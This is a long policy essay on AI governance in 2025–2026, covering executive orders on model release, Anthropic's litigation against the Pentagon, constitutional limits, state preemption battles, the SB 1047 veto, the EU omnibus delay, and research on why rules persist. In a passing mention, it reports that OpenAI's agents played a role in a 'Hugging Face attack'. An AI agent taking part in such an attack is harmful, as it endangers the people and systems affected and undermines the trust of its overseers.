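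Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* presents government favours as a bigger problem than punishments. Executive Order 14409 does not define the "trusted partners" who get a model early. The essay argues that large developers may like this arrangement because they have influence at the White House that smaller companies lack. OpenAI's public objection to the GPT-5.6 process is some evidence against that, though the company still went along with the process.

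FIRE, a free-speech group, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in the California case with the Cato Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress (FIRE, 2026).

### The senators' nine questions

In a letter to the administration on 3 August, Democratic senators asked who decides, under which laws, and how a company can contest a decision (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and whether officials treat developers with similar models alike. Another question was what law allows officials to request changes to a model informally, perhaps while mentioning export controls, and how they record such requests. The senators asked for answers within 30 days.

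They also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, citing a Chinese laboratory's share price, which roughly doubled after the June suspension. A share price can rise for many reasons, but foreign governments noticed the suspension. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron warned at the G7 summit that an American power to "turn off the switch" would damage American AI companies too.

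The non-profit Protect Democracy sued in Washington on 1 September to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Public-records law exempts properly classified material, so the group is more likely to obtain the procedures than the tests.

### The case for secrecy and speed

The government has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as the details of a jailbreak that attackers could use. And an official who sees an attack under way can't wait weeks for a lawyer to write a full explanation.

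The America First Policy Institute, an ally of the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. This accountability argument is reasonable for weapons, but it is weaker when officials decide whether a Canadian programmer may use a chatbot.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives a good reply to the argument for secrecy. The government has long published simple thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI, and it could publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were. Instead, she writes, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses.

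### Does a statute allow it?

An executive order cannot create a power that neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. According to Just Security, courts are likely to reject a compulsory licence for AI models just as firmly if no statute supports it.

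A vague statute might not be enough either. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could approve or reject models.

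The doctrine is less certain to stop an order like the one in June. Commerce relied on a statute that does cover exports, and some justices think the doctrine should not apply to national security or foreign affairs. In February 2026 the Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs because the law he cited did not authorise tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. A challenger would probably do better arguing from the ordinary meaning of "export". Harvard Law Review adds that the administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

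Small differences in wording can decide such cases. The Pentagon used two similar supply-chain statutes against Anthropic. One covers sabotage by "an adversary" and the other covers manipulation by "any person", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic won under the first and lost under the second. The win did not protect it, because "the government only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

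### Notice, reasons and review

The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away someone's property or liberty. This right still applies when the government acts on national security grounds. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government owed Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the order and a chance to rebut it.

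An AI developer could use that precedent against an order based on a secret letter, but would first have to show that the government took away a right it had. Mark and Scher advise regulators to state what entitlement a developer has to a model and when that entitlement begins. Courts also disagree about how much process is enough. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process, MeriTalk reports. In the other case, the appeals court found the process sufficient because the Pentagon had promptly told the company its reasons and let it contest them, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

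The Administrative Procedure Act normally goes further than due process, because it lets a judge examine an agency's evidence and reasons. Lin used it against the Pentagon, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from it. The Act also doesn't cover the president's own decisions, and a court may find that an informal request isn't a final decision and so can't be challenged under it. Congress could remove the export exemption for AI models alone, which would let developers challenge the government's evidence and reasons in court.

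Courts can act quickly. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* shows that Judge Lin first blocked one designation in the same month that Anthropic sued. But the appeals court in Washington did not rule on the other designation until 25 September, 206 days after the Pentagon's formal decision.

Legion, the customer that sued over the 18-day export controls, described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Courts sometimes hear a case after a short order has ended, but only if the plaintiff shows it will probably face the same treatment again. Anthropic could have argued this more easily than a customer could. Instead,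 it told reporters that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

### Are code and answers speech?

A developer could also claim that an order restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. In the 1990s a federal trial court accepted that an export licence requirement restricted the speech of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program. The Supreme Court never settled the question. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) distinguishes source code, which people use to explain ideas, from weights, which mainly instruct a machine.

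A model's answers are harder to classify. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the Constitution protects them because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and because developers make choices like an editor's when they train a model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that it is hard to say whose speech an answer is, since ChatGPT may call Paul the best Beatle even if nobody at OpenAI agrees. The legal scholar Peter Salib would give such answers some protection, but less than a person's own words receive, much as the law does for loudspeakers.

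Even if a court treated a model's answers as speech, a narrow safety order could survive a First Amendment challenge. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted that Congress wanted to protect users' data rather than suppress opinions. The government would have a similar defence for an order disabling a hacking function, but not for one changing a model's answers about the president.

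Motives are difficult to prove, though, because an official who wants to retaliate will naturally point to a contract dispute instead. Lin saw the company's exclusion as retaliation, but the Washington court saw it as a response to the company's refusal of an essential contract term.

The Supreme Court has also required safeguards when officials license speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down a film censorship system because the censor did not have to go to court promptly and prove its case. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licence for model weights include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech.

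### Pressure without an order

Officials may be able to get what they want from a company just by asking. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's insurance regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group, partly by offering to overlook their other violations. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing someone else's speech. To decide whether a request is coercive, judges consider what the official said, whether the official had power over the company, whether the company understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

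OpenAI could have pointed to several of these signs when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6, two weeks after the action against Anthropic. But the rule protects speech, so OpenAI would have had to show that officials were trying to suppress expression rather than keep a hacking tool from criminals. It would also have had to want to sue the government. Customers who lost access could sue, but they would have to prove that the government, rather than OpenAI's own caution, caused the loss.

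A party that wins its case may not receive any money. An appeals court later dismissed the NRA's claim for damages against the regulator because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Compensation

The government must also pay when it takes private property for public use, but a temporary order seldom counts as a taking. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more essential work, and the Supreme Court later denied the owners compensation. In 2002 the Court ruled that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer that lost 18 days of sales would have a weak claim, and its customers would have an even weaker one.

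Congress could create a right to compensation for orders that a court finds baseless. This would help companies harmed by such orders but do less to deter officials, since taxpayers would pay.

### What Congress can keep for itself

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override restrictions on AI models. Congress once had a similar power in many areas through the legislative veto, which let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without the president's agreement. The House alone used it to reverse immigration officials' decision to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, remain in the country. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

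Congress can still cancel an order by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override, well short of two-thirds. If every senator votes, 34 who side with the president are enough to keep an order in force.

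If an order expires after 45 days unless both houses approve an extension, the burden is on the president to win a majority in each, and either house can end the order by doing nothing. But Congress often fails to act, and a justified order could lapse because of a recess or a filibuster, so the law would also have to guarantee a quick vote.

Congress could also forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing an order that lacks published reasons. Since 2014, Congress has used spending laws to bar the Justice Department from using its funds to obstruct state medical marijuana programmes, and courts have stopped prosecutions on that basis. Such limits usually last only as long as the spending law. The president can also veto the law, but doing so risks closing part of the government.

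### Which checks would slow a justified order?

None of the three main safeguards has to delay the start of an order.

| Safeguard | What it is best at catching | When it can happen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | Unequal treatment and improper requests | Within days of the order or request | Officials can classify the embarrassing parts |
| Fast court review | Orders without legal authority or evidence | Soon after the order | Somebody must sue, and judges often defer on security |
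| Congressional override | Orders that have lost political support | Weeks or months later | The president can veto a resolution |

Some invented numbers show when a court should review an order before it takes effect. Suppose a justified order prevents *H* units of harm a day, an unjustified one costs *C* units a day, and a share *p* of orders is justified. A court takes *d* days and makes no mistakes. Waiting for the court costs *p* × *H* × *d* on average, while acting first costs (1 − *p*) × *C* × *d*. The government should therefore act first if

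*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The court's speed does not affect which sequence is better, because *d* appears in both expressions. If *H* is 20 and *C* is 2, acting first is better as long as more than 9 per cent of orders are justified. If so many people depend on the model that *C* is also 20, more than half of the orders must be justified for acting first to be better.

But *p* depends on the checks. Officials who expect a judge to examine their evidence within a week have less reason to issue a bad order, so fast review protects companies even when nobody sues. Officials who pressure a company informally, without ever issuing an order, can avoid both the judge and the expiry date, so disclosure is the main protection against that pressure.

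The law could require officials to record each request to delay or change a model and send the record to Congress within a few days. This would not have slowed the government's request for the GPT-5.6 preview. Some officials would avoid the requirement by hinting at what they want over the phone. The law could also require developers to report these requests, although a company that fears the government may prefer to keep quiet.

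## How limits on AI developers have been undone

By late 2026, presidents, governors and legislators had undone several of the main public limits on AI developers, and officials had stopped enforcing another. No court had struck any down. How a limit is undone determines how many people have to agree and what survives. Companies also undo their own limits, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause and OpenAI's directors did when they reinstated Altman, but the cases here concern public rules.

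### Revocation: the duty to report large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main requirement for developers, in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), was to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report what happened when testers tried to make a model help with biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. The duty began as soon as a company showed that it intended to develop such a model. The order didn't let the government delay a release but, unlike many later rules, it covered models that were never released.

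The department sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed quarterly reports as well, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported their plans for the next six months and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The department had not finalized the proposal when Biden left office, so the survey was apparently the only compulsory collection under the order.

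Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon later threatened to use against Anthropic. Because he relied on an existing statute, he could impose the duty without a vote in Congress, and his successor could cancel it the same way.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and just under 15 months after Biden signed it. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda in total. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Trump did not have to show that the reports required by Biden's order were useless or too expensive.

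Revocation removed the president's instruction but left the statute in place, so a later president could issue a similar instruction. The government also kept its testing body, which the Biden administration had set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government and look for vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems.

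The institute's work changed less than its name did when it became CAISI. In January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models, much as the institute had been set up to do. The loss of developers' duty to report mattered more, because their work with CAISI is voluntary.

Trump later revived some of Biden's ideas in a June 2026 order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that certain tasks in it resemble tasks in the Biden order he had revoked. But the new order came more than 16 months after the revocation, sets its threshold by hacking ability alone, and lets developers refuse to take part.

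### Veto: California's SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so it never took effect. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to have a written safety plan before they began training a very large model. It would also have required them to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", according to the bill text quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*.

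The state attorney general would have received the plans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass deaths.

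Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so would apply strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what models could do. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

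Governor Newsom's argument about small models is a weak reason for vetoing SB 1047, because it supports covering more models rather than rejecting the bill. It looks even weaker because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also uses a computing threshold and exempts smaller companies from its main duties.

The objection about uses applies to some harms better than others. Whether an AI system treats job applicants unfairly depends on how the employer uses it, but a model that can help make a weapon has that ability wherever it is used. Newsom's request for evidence was more reasonable, because in September 2024 nobody could point to anything like the Hugging Face attack.

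SB 53 kept SB 1047's written safety plan, incident reporting and whistleblower protections but dropped its shutdown duty and its ban on dangerous releases. New York's legislature later removed a similar ban from the RAISE Act at the governor's request. Because SB 1047 never took effect, it is unknown whether developers could have met the shutdown duty or how a court would have interpreted "unreasonable risk".

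Ideas from a vetoed bill can return in other legislation. The AI Kill Switch Act would put a shutdown duty into federal law. Wiener won a seat in the House of Representatives in November 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he wants federal safety standards, independent verification and fines.

### Preemption: two years of attempts

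Congress can override state law with federal law (preemption). A single act could remove limits in California, New York and Illinois at once, even without replacing them.

In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Another attempt that year also failed. In November, Trump and House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which many lawmakers consider essential to pass, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

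Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with listed laws could lose their share of about $21 billion in broadband money. The order does not itself cancel any state law (Mondaq, *March 2026*, 2026), and states could keep enforcing their laws until a court stopped them (Farmer, *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, 2026).

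Such pressure may have worked in Colorado before any court ruled. The state's 2024 AI Act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, and it was the only state law that Trump's order named. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. On 14 May 2026, six weeks before it was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices.

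The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had already postponed the act once and Polis had had doubts about it from the start.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were nonetheless increasingly regulating AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

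### From a ceiling to a floor

Supporters of preemption had meanwhile begun to offer federal safety rules in exchange. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to override a California law on disclosing training data and the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

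In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that these federal duties would have expired after three years, along with the preemption. If Congress did nothing, states would have regained their powers at the same time. Companies that wanted to keep states out would therefore have had a reason to support renewing their own federal duties.

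Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group ARI, complained that the draft would turn the states' minimum protections into a national maximum. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Two technology trade groups supported the draft.

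The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act in July. That bill would still have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In September, Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would have let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*.

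On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" in her summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether this would leave companies with the same patchwork of state laws.

It would at least remove some differences. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would presumably replace California's 15-day one. But if a state law had a longer deadline and covered more kinds of incident, it would be harder to tell which law was more protective, and companies would probably ask a court to decide.

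The industry's main argument for a single national rule is cost. CCIA, an industry group that supports preemption, estimates that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster under preemption.

### What changed the politics

Public opinion alone doesn't explain the shift. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, 65 per cent of Americans and 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

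Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants to slow AI development, thinks the events that did the most to build support in Congress were the Hugging Face attack and the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. These events probably gave politicians a sense of urgency about something many voters already wanted.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the elections of 3 November 2026. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, that figure also includes people who were worried about electricity bills rather than dangerous models. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which suggests that many were worried about bills. Wiblin,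 who would have reason to emphasise AI, ranks it only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result.

The timing suggests that the election affected preemption more than the attack did. Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted its agents' role in the attack, and that version still displaced stronger state laws. She published the floor version 16 days after the election. But she had also faced months of criticism and an advertising campaign in her home state, so the election may only have helped her do what she already wanted.

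The new majorities can stop the House from passing preemption on Republican terms, but they cannot easily impose limits of their own. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If all 56 Democrats support a bill, they need four Republicans. Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need

67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators

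and

290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives.

Wiblin suggests attaching measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the defence budget. Republicans tried this method for preemption in 2025.

The elections could matter sooner in the states. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general can sue under consumer law without waiting for a new AI statute, as California's attorney general did.

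### Delay: the EU's omnibus law

The EU postponed some of its limits without repealing them. Its AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or operates medical devices. Many of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, known as the omnibus, came into force on 27 July and delayed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and from 2 August 2028 for others, mainly those built into products that other safety laws already cover.

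The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. That is a fair reason for some delay, since companies cannot easily build products to standards that do not yet exist.

But postponing the duties can have permanent effects. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 may therefore be exempt from duties that would have applied under the original timetable.

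The omnibus changed little for a frontier developer deciding whether to release a model. It left the rules for general-purpose models as they were, and the Commission still gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The omnibus also added bans, from December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### Non-use: limits that nobody enforces

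Officials can also leave a rule in place without enforcing it. On 15 January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips. It was also the first rule to restrict exports of the weights of models above a computing threshold, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. A developer would have needed permission to send such weights to many countries.

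The US Commerce Department's rule restricting AI chip exports required companies to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later. Some reports, including CDO Magazine's *Commerce Department Pulls Plug on AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025), described the rule as already rescinded.

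The department did not submit a final rule rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule for White House review until February 2026, and it withdrew the submission in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Freifeld reported for Reuters that a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the administration. The department insisted that it would not return to the Diffusion Rule. But ten months after the announcement, the rule had still not been formally removed, and companies were relying on a promise not to enforce it.

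In that case officials announced what they were doing. Usually an observer has to infer it. Counting penalties is not enough, because a power that deters every violation also produces no penalties. An observer learns more by counting the known events that could have justified using the power and checking whether its holder at least asked questions about them.

Suppose an active regulator would publicly respond to 30 per cent of known violations, and that its decisions are independent. The chance of seeing no response to three violations is

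0.7³ ≈ 34 per cent,

so silence proves little. After ten violations, the chance falls to

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3 per cent,

and the observer has good reason to think that the regulator has stopped using its power. The 30 per cent is invented, and a cautious regulator would need longer.

By this test, it was too early in December 2026 to say that the Commission was not using its powers over general-purpose models. It had held them for only four months and had already sent several rounds of questions.

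California's SB 53 is harder to judge. According to press reports, the attorney general's suit over the Hugging Face attack relied on nuisance and competition law. SB 53 may have been too narrow for the case, or he may have preferred laws with a longer record in court. Outsiders also cannot count the incidents that developers report to the state in confidence. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of these incidents, which observers can compare with the number of enforcement actions.

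### The limits compared

| Limit | Route | How long it lasted | Who undid it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110's reporting duty | Revocation | Under 15 months | President Trump | A voluntary review, more than 16 months later |
| California's SB 1047 | Veto | Never took effect | Governor Newsom | SB 53, without the shutdown duty or the bar on dangerous releases |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Replacement during federal pressure and lawsuits | Two years on paper, never in effect | Colorado's legislature and governor | A law based mainly on notices |
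| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Attempted preemption | Still law in December 2026 | Nobody so far | Not applicable |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Delay | Postponed six days before many were due to apply | EU legislators | The same duties, from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Diffusion Rule's limits on exporting weights | Non-enforcement | Never enforced, but still not formally rescinded in March 2026, 14 months after it was issued | The Commerce Department | No general replacement by March 2026 |

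## What makes a limit last

A developer that faces a new limit has to guess whether the limit will still exist in a few years. It will hire testers if it expects a testing rule to survive, but it may do better to hire lobbyists and wait if it expects repeal. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in monetary policy, public debt and the design of government agencies.

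### Why governments break promises they meant to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with the example of houses on a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, dams cost less than letting the houses flood, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and move to the flood plain despite the announcement.

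The paper also gives a mathematical version with two periods. Let *S* be society's welfare, *x*₁ and *x*₂ people's choices in each period, and π₂ the government's policy in the second. The functions *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe how people's choices respond to policy and to earlier choices. A government planning ahead should count the term

(∂*X*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)],

which is the effect of the later policy on earlier choices, multiplied by what those choices are worth to society. By the second period people have already made their first choices. A government that then does whatever looks best ignores this term and breaks its promise.

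The government in this example is neither greedy nor short-sighted. Stokey (2003) emphasises in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

A government that threatens to withdraw dangerous AI models has difficulty following through once hospitals and banks depend on them. A developer that expects officials to relent has a reason to sign up such customers quickly.

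Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. They also recommend procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that Congress could set rules for taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. Politicians would then gain little by changing a rule to deal with an immediate problem.

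### Dividing the power to break a promise

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) ask how the English Crown persuaded people to lend it money. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 to get it back.

A ruler can build a reputation for keeping promises, but the wish to protect it won't restrain a desperate ruler. A king who may lose his throne in a war cares little about what lenders will think in ten years. A government that believed it was losing a race for a decisive technology might care as little about keeping its safety promises.

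After England's revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament also assigned particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. Both sides had reasons to keep the bargain. Parliament had removed two kings, and it gave the new one enough tax revenue to fight France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

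Historians dispute how much of this the new constitution explains. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after 1688 and rose and fell with its wars. If they are right, lenders needed a long record of repayment as well as a better constitution.

Two cases do fit the argument. The reporting duty that President Biden imposed ended with one signature from his successor, whereas California can repeal SB 53 only through its legislature. But dividing power also makes a limit harder to create. Even after the 2026 elections, Democrats would probably need Republican votes to pass a federal AI law.

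### What winners and losers build into an agency

In 1989, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that lawmakers design agencies badly on purpose because they know they may lose the next election. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on his chapter, the winning side writes detailed instructions into the law, fills the agency with professionals and limits the number of political appointees. These choices protect the agency from the next government but can make it rigid.

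The losing side usually has enough votes to demand concessions, such as political appointees who can redirect the agency and procedures that let companies appeal and delay. Moe's example is the American workplace-safety agency, which got awkward mandates from the unions and a fragmented structure from business.

De Figueiredo (2000), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, objects that theories of this kind ignore crucial variation. For instance, a party that rarely wins elections has a strong reason to restrict an agency, while a party that expects to win most of them has little reason to, because it will usually control the agency.

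Moe's account is a useful warning about the AI bills, but it is hard to apply to a particular clause. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets the Commerce Secretary overrule the specialist who advises on emergency orders, and it gives developers a hearing. An opponent might ask for both provisions to weaken the regulator, but a supporter might also want them so that elected officials stay responsible and companies get fair treatment.

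### Companies that reorganise around a rule

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik follows American reforms after they became law and finds that a reform lasts when companies and voters adapt to it. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978. The airlines then built new route networks, new carriers entered the market, and the board that had set fares closed at the end of 1984. To restore regulation, Congress would have had to create a new agency and undo a great deal of private investment.

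The 1986 tax reform was just as celebrated at the time. Congress removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but few people had a strong reason to defend the simpler system. Within a few years, Congress was raising rates and adding new breaks.

An AI limit could last longer if it gains defenders. If a law requires annual audits, audit firms will hire staff to do them and oppose repeal. Developers that have paid for good safeguards may join them if repeal would help a competitor that spent less. But an audit firm has the same reason to defend a useless audit, so a limit can survive for years without protecting anyone.

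### How often laws, agencies and orders end

In 1976, Herbert Kaufman reported that 148 of the 175 government organisations he studied from 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis instead followed agencies from their creation, and reported in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62 per cent of those created since 1946 had disappeared by 1997. The results may differ partly because many of Kaufman's organisations had already survived their riskiest years by 1923.

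Lewis used survival analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how an agency's risk of being terminated changes with circumstances. He found that political turnover was a primary cause. In a further 2004 study, he found that agencies with more protection from presidential control lasted longer.

Three other studies looked at programmes, laws and executive orders:

- Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) traced every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. Congress was more likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when its party balance differed greatly from that of the Congress that had created it.
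- Maltzman and Shipan (2008) used survival analysis on major federal laws passed since the 1950s. Congress was more likely to amend laws that had passed under divided government, when one party held the presidency and the other at least part of Congress.
- Thrower (2017) studied executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Presidents were more likely to revoke an order if its author had been ideologically distant from them.

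Divided power can have different effects at different times, so Maltzman and Shipan's result need not conflict with North and Weingast's argument. When a law passes, division may force a compromise that neither side likes. Afterwards, it makes the law harder to repeal. A bipartisan AI law might therefore be safe from repeal but still be amended often.

These studies mostly measure formal changes, so they would count a rule as still in place if an agency kept it without enforcing it, as the Commerce Department did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

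Small differences in yearly risk matter a great deal over a decade. If a limit has a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year, the chance that it survives ten years is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent.

At 15 per cent a year, the figure is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20 per cent.

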